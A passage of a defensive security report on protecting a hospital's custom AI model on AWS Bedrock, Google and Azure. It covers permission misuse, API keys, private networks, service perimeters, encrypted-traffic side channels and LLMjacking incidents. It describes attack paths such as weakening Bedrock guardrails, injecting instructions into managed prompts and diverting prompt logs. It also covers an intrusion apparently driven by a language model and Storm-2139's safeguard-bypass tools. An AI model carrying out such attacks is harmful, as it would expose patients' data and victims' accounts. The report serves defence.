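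If the hospital fine-tuned the model on Bedrock, the bucket contains the training letters instead. A thief who read them would have the patients' records and could use them to fine-tune a similar model from any open-weight base.

### How a training job borrows permissions

A training job has to read the letters and write its metrics even when the data scientist who started it is offline. It does this under a service identity, the same kind of account as the Azure managed identity and Google service agent that use a customer's key. On AWS, this is called a service role. AWS advises customers to create one specifically for customisation, with a trust relationship that lets Bedrock assume it. The role should be able to read the training and validation data and write to the output bucket, and have no other access unless the job needs it.

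The data scientist chooses the service role when she submits the job, and the job then runs with that role's permissions instead of hers. This can be useful, because she can train a model on letters she is not allowed to open. But it also lets someone with few permissions run a job with more permissions than their own.

Suppose the hospital's account contains an old service role that can read every bucket and that Bedrock is allowed to assume. A data scientist who cannot open the personnel files could submit a training job under that role and name a payroll file as the training data. If she could also send prompts to the finished model, she could ask it about her colleagues' salaries. AWS would have checked each request correctly, even though she never had permission to read the file.

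The `iam:PassRole` permission defends against this by controlling which roles a person may hand to a service. The hospital's policy lets the training role pass only one service role, and only to Bedrock. If an administrator had put an asterisk in place of the service role's name, the payroll trick would work. AWS lists `iam:PassRole` for more than ten Bedrock operations, including importing a model, running prompts in bulk and creating an agent (a program in which a model decides which tools to use).

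An attacker can also take over a program that already has a powerful role. *Novel attack techniques targeting the underlying infrastructure of Bedrock applications*, a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS conference, describes Bedrock agents as a way to gain privileges, because they can expose access keys and other secrets available to them. The hospital should therefore judge an agent's risk by its service role as well as by who may use it.

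### Signatures, tokens and how long they last

AWS also has to verify which role a request comes from. Normally the program signs each request with a secret key and sends the signature but not the key, so someone who intercepts the request can't use it to sign a different one. The program can sign with temporary credentials, which expire automatically.

Bedrock also accepts bearer tokens, which AWS calls API keys. A program puts the token itself in the request, and anyone who has the token can use it. The connection is encrypted, but the token can still leak from the program's source code or settings. In *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, the cloud security company Wiz found it surprising that AWS had departed from its usual signatures.

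| | Temporary signed credentials | Short-term API key | Long-term API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent with each request | A signature | The key itself | The key itself |
| Lifetime | Until the session ends | Until the session ends, or 12 hours if sooner | From one day to indefinite |
| Permissions | Those of the role | Those of the role that generated the key | Those of an IAM user, a permanent account |
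| AWS's advice | Use whenever possible | Use where software cannot sign requests | Use only where nothing else works |

The ranking comes from AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys*. AWS's *API keys* is slightly more permissive, recommending short-term keys for production and long-term keys only for exploration. AWS's incident-response team still finds that attackers most often get in through exposed long-term credentials, which is a good reason to discourage them.

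Each kind of API key carries a different risk. People generate short-term keys on their own machines, so AWS has no record of their creation and cannot prevent it. Customers can therefore only forbid their use. AWS logs the creation of long-term keys, but they can last far longer than intended. The example in AWS's guidance is valid for 36,500 days, or about a century. Creating a long-term key in the Bedrock console also creates an IAM user whose standard permissions cover some actions in IAM and AWS's key management service as well as Bedrock.

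According to AWS, API keys can be used to train, copy and delete custom models as well as to send prompts. A key leaked from the letter-writing program would let a stranger send prompts to one model, but an administrator's key could let them copy every model in the account.

If a long-term key leaks, the hospital can deactivate or delete it. For a short-term key, the hospital has to end the session used to create it or deny the key's owner the `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken` permission. A letter-writing program that can sign its requests doesn't need API keys, so the hospital could block everyone in its organisation from creating or using them.

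### The second endpoint

A rule against API keys also has to cover Mantle, a newer Bedrock endpoint with its own permissions. `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference` lets a role send prompts, `bedrock-mantle:CreateFineTuningJob` lets it start a tuning job, and `bedrock-mantle:CreateCustomizedModel` lets it import weights. AWS lists no Mantle action for copying, sharing or exporting a model.

The hospital's three roles have no Mantle permissions, so AWS would refuse any attempt they made to use it. But a suspended employee with a broad Mantle permission could still use models through Mantle after an administrator denied them `bedrock:InvokeModel`, and the administrator might not realise this. Blocking API keys completely requires denying `CallWithBearerToken` for both endpoints.

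Mantle accepts either API keys or signed requests, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* ranks bearer tokens last of the three ways to log in. But Anthropic's desktop app supports only a bearer token with Mantle, which an administrator puts into the app's settings. If the hospital gave all its staff the same settings, they would share one identity, and the log would not show which doctor made each request.

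Organisation-wide denials have also failed on Mantle, where Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* found that AWS did not enforce them for long-term keys. AWS had fixed this flaw by 26 January 2026, according to Aviatrix.

### Eight attack paths that start from a permission

In March 2026, the security news site The Hacker News published eight ways to attack Bedrock, worked out by researchers at the security company XM Cyber. Several involve features that the hospital's letter-writing program may not use, such as knowledge bases (collections of company documents that a model can search), flows (fixed sequences of steps) and managed prompts (templates that several applications share).

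| Permission the attacker has | Target | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| **To read data or secrets** | | |
| `s3:GetObject`, or access to stored passwords | Sources of a knowledge base | Read the documents directly, or log in to connected services such as SharePoint |
| `bedrock:GetKnowledgeBase`, plus network access and credentials | Database behind a knowledge base | Take control of the searchable index |
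| **To change Bedrock's settings** | | |
| `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Logs of prompts | Send future logs to the attacker's own bucket |
| `bedrock:UpdateAgent` or `bedrock:CreateAgent` | Agent | Rewrite its instructions or, with a further permission, attach a malicious tool |
| `bedrock:UpdateFlow` | Flow | Add a step that sends data elsewhere, or remove an authorisation check |
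| `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` or `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` | Guardrail | Weaken or remove the filter |
| `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` | Managed prompt | Insert instructions into every application that uses it |
| **To change code in another service** | | |
| `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` or `lambda:PublishLayer` | Program that an agent uses | Run malicious code whenever the agent uses that program |

An attacker who can read the existing log bucket doesn't need to redirect the logs, and one who can delete logs can remove the evidence of an attack.

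In all eight paths, the attacker already has a permission and uses it as AWS designed it to work. AWS therefore has no software flaw to patch, and customers have to remove permissions that people and programs don't need. The paths through agents and flows may be harder to use than XM Cyber suggests, because AWS lists `iam:PassRole` among the permissions for updating an agent or a flow. A company that limits that permission might block some of these changes.

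Eli Shparaga, who wrote the article, works for XM Cyber, which sells security products, and recommends "mapping attack paths" as part of the remedy. The article is useful as a list of permissions to check, but it does not estimate how many companies grant them too freely and gives no evidence of how often attackers succeed.

The logging path is the most serious for the hospital because Bedrock can log the full text of prompts, which here contain the notes of current inpatients. An attacker with only the logging permission could collect these notes without using the model or opening the bucket of training letters. None of the hospital's three roles has this permission, and an organisation-wide rule could deny it to everyone except a security team. None of the listed paths gives an attacker the model's weights.

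### What a permission cannot cover

A hospital's records system can limit each doctor to their own patients, but the custom model can't, because training combined all the letters into one set of weights. AWS can check whether a doctor may send a prompt to the model, but no policy can deny access to a fact the model learned from one patient's letter, because that fact is not a separate resource. AWS therefore treats data authorisation as distinct from user authorisation. If only some staff may know a fact, the hospital has to keep it out of the training letters or train a separate model that only those staff can use.

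## What does a private network connection protect, and what does it leave open?

AWS checks permissions on every request, but most permissions apply wherever the request comes from. A thief with the letter-writing program's credentials could send prompts to the hospital's model from a home computer. Network controls let the hospital restrict where requests come from and where its data can go.

### What encryption in transit hides

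A doctor's request may cross several networks before it reaches the model. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary web browsing, encrypts the patient's notes on the way. In 2024, according to AWS Community's *Build GenAI Applications Using Amazon Bedrock With AWS PrivateLink*, Bedrock always encrypted data in transit with TLS 1.2. A connection works in three steps:

1. The hospital's program and Bedrock agree on a version of TLS and a set of ciphers. Bedrock presents a certificate, a signed document that lets the program check it has not reached an impostor.
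2. The two sides use public-key cryptography to establish a secret key that an eavesdropper cannot work out.
3. They use that key and a fast cipher, such as AES, to encrypt the prompt and the answer.

An eavesdropper cannot read the notes or change them unnoticed, but can still see the network addresses at both ends and the time and size of each packet of data. The usual ciphers barely disguise size. Leaving compression aside, Microsoft (2025) gives the relationship as

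size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

TLS also hides nothing from the party at the other end. Bedrock has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it.

A private connection changes who can watch the hospital's traffic and, with further settings, who can reach the model. The hospital doesn't need one to keep the text of the notes secret from eavesdroppers, because TLS protects it just as well on the public internet.

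### One request through a private endpoint

Suppose the letter-writing program runs in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a network inside AWS that the hospital controls. If the hospital gives this network no internet access, the program cannot reach Bedrock's public address. A private endpoint, which uses a technology AWS calls PrivateLink, gives Bedrock a private address inside the hospital's network.

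A request then travels as follows, according to AWS and its walkthrough, AWS's *Use Amazon Web Services PrivateLink to set up private access*:

1. The program looks up Bedrock's usual name, such as `bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`. If the hospital has turned on private DNS, the lookup returns the endpoint's private address. Otherwise, the program's developers must write the endpoint's own address into the code.
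2. The program sends the request, still encrypted with TLS, to a network interface (a virtual network card) that AWS has placed in the hospital's network.
3. AWS checks the endpoint policy, which lists who may do what through this endpoint, as well as the program's own permissions.
4. If both allow the request, it crosses AWS's network to Bedrock without touching the public internet.

The default endpoint policy allows everything. AWS's sample policy permits only sending prompts, but it still lets any identity send them to any model. The hospital's policy should also name its own program's role and deployment. Otherwise, an employee inside the network could log in with credentials from a personal AWS account and use the hospital's private endpoint to send patients' notes to a model in that account.

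Bedrock has five groups of operations, each with its own private endpoint. A program that only sends prompts needs `bedrock-runtime`, while a data scientist who submits training jobs from the same isolated network also needs `bedrock`. Two others are for agents. The fifth is for Mantle, and AWS (2026) announced private access to it in 13 Regions on 12 February 2026.

A policy for the Mantle endpoint has to use Mantle's own permission names. But the hospital may not want this endpoint. In 2026, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, guardrails worked only on `bedrock-runtime`, which AWS also recommended for new applications. Without internet access or a Mantle endpoint, programs inside the hospital's network have no direct route to Mantle.

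### One training job through the hospital's network

A training job runs on machines in AWS's accounts, but the hospital can make it fetch the discharge letters through the hospital's own VPC. This setting is optional. AWS's *Model customization access and security* describes the process:

1. When the data scientist submits the job, she lists the subnets (sections of the VPC) and security groups (rules about permitted traffic) that it should use.
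2. Bedrock uses the job's service role to create a network interface in one of those subnets and labels it with the job's identifier.
3. The job connects through that interface to a private endpoint for S3 and downloads the letters.
4. It uploads its training metrics by the same route.

The service role needs extra permissions to create and delete network interfaces. AWS's sample policy limits these permissions to the chosen subnets and to interfaces labelled for customisation jobs. AWS's *(Optional) Protect custom model import jobs using a VPC* describes the same arrangement for imported models.

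The hospital gains a record of the job's connections. AWS says customers can use VPC Flow Logs to monitor all traffic in and out of the job's containers, the isolated environments where the training software runs. Flow logs list addresses and amounts of data but not contents, so the hospital could spot an unexpected connection but not tell which letters went through it.

The hospital can also allow access to the bucket of letters only through its S3 endpoint, as AWS's *(Example) Restrict data access to your Amazon S3 data using VPC* explains. A thief with a stolen password could not then download the letters from outside the VPC. A training job would fail if the data scientist forgot the VPC settings, which is better than succeeding over a route the hospital does not monitor. Staff who browse the bucket from an office computer would lose access too, unless the hospital made an exception for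 them.

The S3 endpoint needs its own policy. Without one, a program on the hospital's network could use the endpoint to upload letters to a stranger's bucket without sending them over the internet. AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* includes a policy that stops training machines from downloading Amazon's own software packages, which are also in S3 buckets. For the hospital, a list of permitted buckets would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the hospital can't list every bucket a thief might create.

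### Turning off the public route

Creating a private endpoint does not close the public one. Google Cloud says its private connection options "don't eliminate public internet accessibility" for the platform's interfaces. Callers still need permission, but anyone who steals a permitted caller's credentials can use them from the internet.

Azure customers can restrict public traffic with a setting called public network access. Journey of the Geek's *Microsoft Foundry* explains that Azure's ready-made services accept public traffic by default and that customers configure the setting on the Foundry account. Microsoft lets them allow all networks, allow only selected addresses, or disable public access. With public access disabled, customers connect through private endpoints. They can still exempt a few Azure services, including Azure AI Search and Azure Machine Learning, if the service's managed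 identity has a suitable role.

Disabling public access also exposes mistakes in the network settings. Foundry uses the same web address for public and private connections. Computers inside the customer's network should translate it to a private address, and computers elsewhere to a public one. If an administrator forgets to link the private address records to the network, computers inside also get the public address. The program then keeps working over the public route if public access is enabled, and nobody may notice the mistake. If public access is disabled, the program stops working and somebody investigates.

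On AWS, the hospital can get a similar result with the permission condition `aws:SourceVpce`, which checks the private endpoint a request came through. An organisation-wide rule could use this condition to deny Bedrock requests that did not come through the hospital's endpoint. The rule would need exceptions for AWS services that make requests on the hospital's behalf, or it could break the hospital's own jobs. It also wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over a machine inside the network.

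### What a service perimeter adds

Suppose a data scientist is allowed to read the discharge letters and also has a personal Google Cloud project. She could copy the letters from the hospital's storage to her own. A permission check and a private connection would not necessarily stop her, because her credentials are valid and the data might never leave Google's network.

A service perimeter is a boundary around a group of projects and services that blocks calls across it in both directions, even when the caller has valid credentials. Google's version is called VPC Service Controls. Google Cloud lists training data, customers' models, prompts and batch job results among the things that cannot leave the perimeter. Once a customer adds the Agent Platform to a perimeter, Google also blocks all public access to it, including through Google's web console, except from sources on an allowlist. Google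 recommends protecting every service that supports the perimeter. If the hospital protected the model but not the storage service, the data scientist could still copy the letters.

To combine the perimeter with the private route, Google recommends sending private traffic to a "restricted" set of addresses, which serve only the interfaces that a perimeter can protect.

In 2026, Google's documentation listed several gaps that matter for custom models:

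- **Tuning.** Perimeter support covered the tuning pipelines for Gemini 2.5, an older PaLM 2 model, BERT, T5 and a family of text-embedding models. Google separately listed the tuning of open models as supported. It did not list Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which some customers could tune by June 2026, so the hospital would have to ask Google before tuning it inside a perimeter.
- **Logging.** Google's request and response logging does not work inside a perimeter. If the hospital wanted to know what an intruder had asked the model, its own program would have to keep the record. That record would contain patients' notes and would need protection of its own.
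- **Existing endpoints.** If a customer created a serving endpoint before adding the project to a perimeter, attempts to deploy a model to it fail. Requests to an older shared public endpoint fail too. The customer has to create new endpoints.
- **Existing agents.** An agent that a customer deployed before adding the project to the perimeter stays unprotected and can still reach the public internet.

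The problem with agents is the most dangerous because the hospital may not notice it. A failed endpoint is obvious, but agents deployed before the perimeter was created keep running as before. The hospital should create the perimeter first or redeploy every existing agent afterwards.

Azure's equivalent, a network security perimeter, is less mature. Microsoft describes the perimeter's support for Foundry as a public preview. For the older Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft's *Add an Azure OpenAI service to a network security perimeter (preview) (classic)* advises against using the preview in production and says it comes without a service guarantee.

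Customers start with the perimeter in learning mode, which records the calls that its rules would block, but the public-access switch still controls public access. In enforced mode, the perimeter's rules override the switch. A hospital that left its perimeter in learning mode after a trial could therefore still have an open public endpoint.

Even in enforced mode, the perimeter covers only the data plane, which carries prompts and files. Someone outside the perimeter might still be able to use an administrator's stolen credentials on the management plane. The perimeter can stop Foundry from sending diagnostic logs to outside storage for requests that use Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, but logs of requests made with API keys can still leave.

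AWS customers can build a similar boundary from organisation-wide rules, endpoint policies and bucket policies. This takes more work, and a mistake in any of them can leave a gap.

### Outbound traffic from the provider's machines

Training machines can also start connections themselves. This matters most when the hospital runs its own training code, because that code usually relies on free software packages from the internet. A malicious package would run on the machines that hold the discharge letters and could send the letters to the package's author.

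On Google's platform, the machines in the tenant projects that Google runs for a customer generally have internet access by default. Their traffic leaves directly from Google's side, so it would not pass through a firewall on the hospital's own network. Google blocks this access when the customer puts the project inside a perimeter. Customers who connect the machines to their network by "peering", a direct link between two private networks, also need a setting that removes the machines' default route to the internet.

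The block stops legitimate downloads too. If a training pipeline installs a package from PyPI, the public library of Python software, the installation fails with a timeout. Google suggests building the packages into the job's software image or keeping approved copies in a private repository. Either way, the hospital can inspect the packages first. If a job needs the internet, the hospital can run a proxy, a relay server on its own network, to log and limit the job's connections.

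Reinforcement fine-tuning may cause a problem here, because a customer's grader can run at a web address outside Google's platform. The hospital should test whether its perimeter lets the training job reach the grader.

Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2025) describes two settings that together limit Azure OpenAI's outbound connections to an approved list of domain names. Foundry can also route an agent's connections through the customer's own network, where a firewall can inspect them.

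Some agent tools bypass the private connection. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Bing, web search and SharePoint tools work in a network-isolated Foundry project but communicate over public endpoints. If a doctor asked an agent about a rare combination of symptoms, the agent might include those symptoms in a web search, even though the doctor's connection was private. Customers can block these tools with Azure policies. Tracing, which records an agent's steps, did not yet support a private connection to Azure's monitoring service.

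### What encrypted traffic still reveals

A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. If each packet contains one token, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token from the packet sizes. An answer beginning "The patient has diabetes" might produce the lengths 3, 7, 3 and 8. Many sentences fit that pattern, but a longer sequence leaves fewer plausible ones.

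In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn such sequences back into text. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Defences include adding random padding to each packet and sending several tokens together.

#### Whisper Leak

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or published *Whisper Leak*, an attack that aims only to detect whether a chat is about a chosen topic. It can work even when a provider groups tokens together. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each answer, they recorded only the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering chats and tested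 them on 20 versions of the question kept out of training.

The attack's success score combines precision (the share of flagged chats that are about the topic) and recall (the share of chats on the topic that the attacker catches). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. The attack scored 98% or more against 13 of the 28 models.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well an eavesdropper would do if only one chat in about 10,000 concerned the topic. The table gives some of their results:

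| Model and provider tested | Best score | Projected precision at 5% recall | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
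| Nova Lite, Amazon | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The projected precision of 100% is less solid than it looks. The published figures fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated chats, in which the best classifiers raised no false alarms. A single false alarm among 2,300 would correspond to about four among 10,000. At 20% recall, the eavesdropper would catch the one real chat only a fifth of the time, so precision would fall to

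0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4%.

The experiment therefore shows that the topic leaks, but it is too small to show that someone could search a whole country's traffic without many false alarms. Microsoft also warns that the precision figures are projections. However, the attack on one model improved as the researchers collected more data, and a real attacker could watch the same person for weeks.

GPT-4o mini was easier to attack at OpenAI than at Microsoft, so the leak depends on how a provider serves a model as well as on the model itself. Amazon's two Nova models were among the three with the lowest scores, which is mildly reassuring for a hospital on Bedrock. However, McDonald and Bar Or did not establish why, and they did not test custom versions.

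#### The providers' fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. Amazon and Google were not among the four providers that Microsoft named as having deployed protections by November.

OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length to each streamed piece. Microsoft copied the idea, and Mistral did something similar. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, the padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. That judgement is plausible despite the small drop, because the table shows that at a score of 93.4%, the attack's projected precision was only 1.5% at 20% recall.

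The other defences also helped only partly. Grouping five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but reduced the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

#### Medical chats and custom models

A provider's padding may not protect the hospital's own application. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *NetEcho* that the padding covers the connection between the provider and the customer's server. The server removes it and often streams the tokens without padding to the user's browser. In the hospital, this second connection runs from the letter-writing program to the doctor's screen.

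Zhang and colleagues tested this with medical questions in ten categories. When an eavesdropper watched GPT-4o's direct interface, which groups tokens, a classifier identified the category 73% of the time. Accuracy was 92% for a chatbot built on a GPT model with a common web framework. Zhang and colleagues then used language models to reconstruct the conversations and, by their own measures of similarity, recovered about 80% of the content of the medical prompts and 65% of the content of the answers.

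The medical questions tested had a fixed structure and asked the model to choose a disease from a list, so free-form notes would probably be harder to recover. The attacker also needed access to the same application to collect examples, which a curious colleague in a hospital might have.

Techniques that speed up a model can add to the leak. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead using a method that needs little compute, and the main model checks them together. Easy passages therefore arrive in larger groups than hard ones. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) uses the example of a medical chatbot with a fixed set of questions. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, an eavesdropper could tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent with 78% to 100% accuracy, depending on the speculative decoding method. When the model's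 answers were more random, accuracy fell as low as 24%, compared with 2% by chance.

Further training can leave a recognisable pattern in a model's encrypted traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Two of the models shared the same Qwen base, but one had received extra training in scientific reasoning, and the classifier recognised each at least 96% of the time. Using only the traffic from the answers, it also identified which of six kinds of task a user had set, with 67% accuracy against 17% by chance.

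Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server and gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers. A busy cloud service with thousands of custom models would be harder to analyse. Even so, an eavesdropper who had collected examples from the hospital's model might be able to tell when a doctor was using it.

Companies could use the same signals to find unapproved AI tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites research that identified the agent behind encrypted traffic with a score of 0.866 out of 1, and concludes that agents' behaviour can in principle be learned from network traffic.

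#### What the hospital can do about it

Microsoft's examples of possible eavesdroppers include a government with access to an internet provider and someone on the same Wi-Fi network. A private endpoint keeps both off the connection between the letter-writing program and Bedrock, but AWS and anyone who has broken into the hospital's network can still see the packets. The endpoint does not change the packets' sizes or timing, so the same classifiers could work on them.

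The private endpoint also doesn't protect a doctor who opens the letter-writing program on hotel Wi-Fi. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a computer's traffic through one encrypted connection, would hide which service the doctor was using, but not necessarily the timing of a streamed answer.

Turning off streaming removes the pattern itself. If Bedrock returns the whole letter at once and the program passes it on in the same way, an eavesdropper learns roughly how long the letter is and how long it took to write, but not the length of each word. The hospital can enforce this in Bedrock by not granting the `bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream` permission, but it must separately ensure that the program does not stream the letter to the browser. Doctors would wait a little longer for the first words, but they have to read the whole letter before signing it anyway.

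## What can an attacker do with stolen credentials, and how is it detected?

A thief with the letter-writing program's credentials can send the hospital's model a prompt and read the answer, whereas an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection has to guess what the model wrote.

### Why encryption does not stop a valid credential

Encryption protects the model from someone who has its files but no permission to use them, so it doesn't stop a credential thief, who has permission and doesn't need the files. AWS identifies the thief as the program's role, so the thief's prompt passes both the permission check and Bedrock's test-text check. Bedrock then decrypts the weights and answers as usual, and TLS hides the conversation from eavesdroppers.

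Network controls help more. A rule that accepts requests only through the hospital's private endpoint blocks an attacker who uses stolen credentials from home, but not one who uses them on a hospital machine. An attacker with an administrator's credentials may also be able to change the rule.

The damage depends on whose credentials the attacker has. A narrow role like the letter-writing program's is of limited use, so attackers often use the first credential they find to look for one with more access.

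### Stealing model access to use or resell

LLMjacking is the unauthorised use or resale of access to large language models (LLMs) on a victim's account. Sysdig, the cloud security company that first identified the attack in May 2024, compares it to cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The victim pays in both cases, but an LLMjacking bill grows much faster.

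Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). They saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the attackers, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Most attackers got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. One group also set up a web page that invited people to join a circle of LLM users and asked them to paste in text from the real service's website. The text contained an active access token, so the group didn't need a password or a second login code.

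Criminals resell this access through "LLM mixers", relay services that pool stolen keys. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) puts a legitimate plan at $100 to $250. The same operation made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second, and left a victim with nearly $1 million in costs. A reseller would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to cover that bill, so the price is viable only if someone else pays for the usage.

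In several of the incidents, the victim had never switched on the cloud provider's LLM services, so the attackers switched them on. A company can therefore be a target even if it has no AI project. A reseller would probably be less interested in the hospital's discharge-letter model than in the powerful public models available through the same account.

Resold access can also support further attacks. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as attributing the rise to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC did not say how much of the resold access came from stolen accounts. It named Artex as the framework receiving the most attention. Microsoft's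 *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using Artex to search GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the secrets that applications log in with. AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations. Attackers may thus use stolen model access to steal more credentials.

### The AWS intrusion of November 2025

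On 28 November 2025, an intruder gained full control of a company's AWS account in eight minutes. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the attack for Sysdig:

1. The intruder looked for public storage buckets with names typical of AI tools. Some held documents for an AI system to search, along with working credentials for a test user.
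2. The test user could look around most of the account and change the code of programs in Lambda. The intruder tried to take on several roles with names such as "sysadmin", but AWS refused.
3. One existing Lambda program ran under an administrator's role. The intruder replaced its code three times. The first version targeted a user called "adminGH", who turned out not to be an administrator. A later version created a new access key for a real one and returned the key in the program's output.

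This route relied on `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`, one of the permissions on XM Cyber's list of attack paths.

The intruder then spread the work over five user accounts and 14 role sessions, which Brucato and Clark count as 19 identities. One session was named "pwned". The intruder gave new access keys to four existing users. The fifth user was a new administrator called "backdoor-admin".

On Bedrock, the intruder listed the account's custom and public models and checked whether the company was recording prompts, which it wasn't. The intruder then called nine public models, including Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and accepted the sales terms that some Claude models required.

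Brucato and Clark do not say what those calls cost. The intruder also tried five times to rent one of AWS's most powerful machines for AI, but none were available. The intruder did rent a smaller one at $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes, at a cost of less than $3. It would have cost about $23,600 a month if left running.

The intruder lost access before installing a planned back door, a web address that would have issued Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it. By then, the intruder had collected passwords and other secrets, source code, internal files and logs, which the company could not get back by stopping the model calls.

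Brucato and Clark think the intruder used a language model throughout, because one script tried to download training code from an Anthropic page that does not exist and the intruder tried account numbers such as 123456789012. Sysdig has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for detecting such attacks, but this evidence is specific and hard to explain otherwise. A security team that reads its alerts each morning will be hours late if an attacker can become an administrator in eight minutes.

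### Storm-2139 and the resale of Azure access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' Azure OpenAI API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys came from public websites. Microsoft calls the group behind the scheme Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a supply chain in which creators wrote tools to bypass an AI service's safeguards, providers adapted the tools and sold access, and users generated images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Malpedia's *Storm-2139*, an entry in a reference database of cyber threats, identifies the model as DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

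The group ran reverse proxies, relay servers that attach a stolen key to a paying user's request and forward it to the AI service, so the request appears to come from the key's owner. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that one defendant's version used Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so the scheme was not limited to Azure.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. Microsoft did not publish a total cost. Someone who emailed its lawyers claimed that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, but several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

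If a group like this used the hospital's keys, the hospital would be billed for the usage. The provider's records would also show the hospital's account generating illegal images, and the hospital would have to prove that somebody else had made them.

### Has anyone stolen a custom model this way?

Neither case is known to have involved the theft of a custom model. Storm-2139 used DALL-E. The Sysdig intruder asked AWS for a list of custom models, but Brucato and Clark name only public models among those the intruder called. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar third case, from September 2026, in which attackers used an AWS administrator's leaked key to subscribe to models and run up charges.

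The closest known case is the breach of Fireworks AI, the specialist provider that also runs customers' models inside Foundry. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. It initially found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they went through that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program.

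Fireworks updated its account in November. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, says the attackers obtained data including customers' secrets, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, says more specifically that they accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, said the incident affected a "limited number" of accounts.

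It is unclear whether the stolen weights were adapters, checkpoints or parts of finished models, and an incomplete set may not run. Even so, the breach shows that criminals who normally want money can obtain customers' training data and at least part of their models. The attackers started with the provider's own credentials, so a customer could have lost its data even if it had managed its own passwords perfectly.

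The attacker got into the AWS account in a more ordinary way. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2025 report in which the security company Tenable found that 14% of organisations using Bedrock had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of AI training data. Not all of those buckets were open, but a single wrong setting could have opened the rest.

### The records that reveal an intruder

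Three sets of records can help the hospital find a thief on Bedrock.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Is it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management log, in CloudTrail | Who called which operation and when, including calls to models and changes to roles | The text of prompts and answers | AWS recommends that customers set up CloudTrail |
| Key-use log, also in CloudTrail | Requests to use the hospital's key, and new grants | Calls to public models, which do not need that key | Part of the CloudTrail record |
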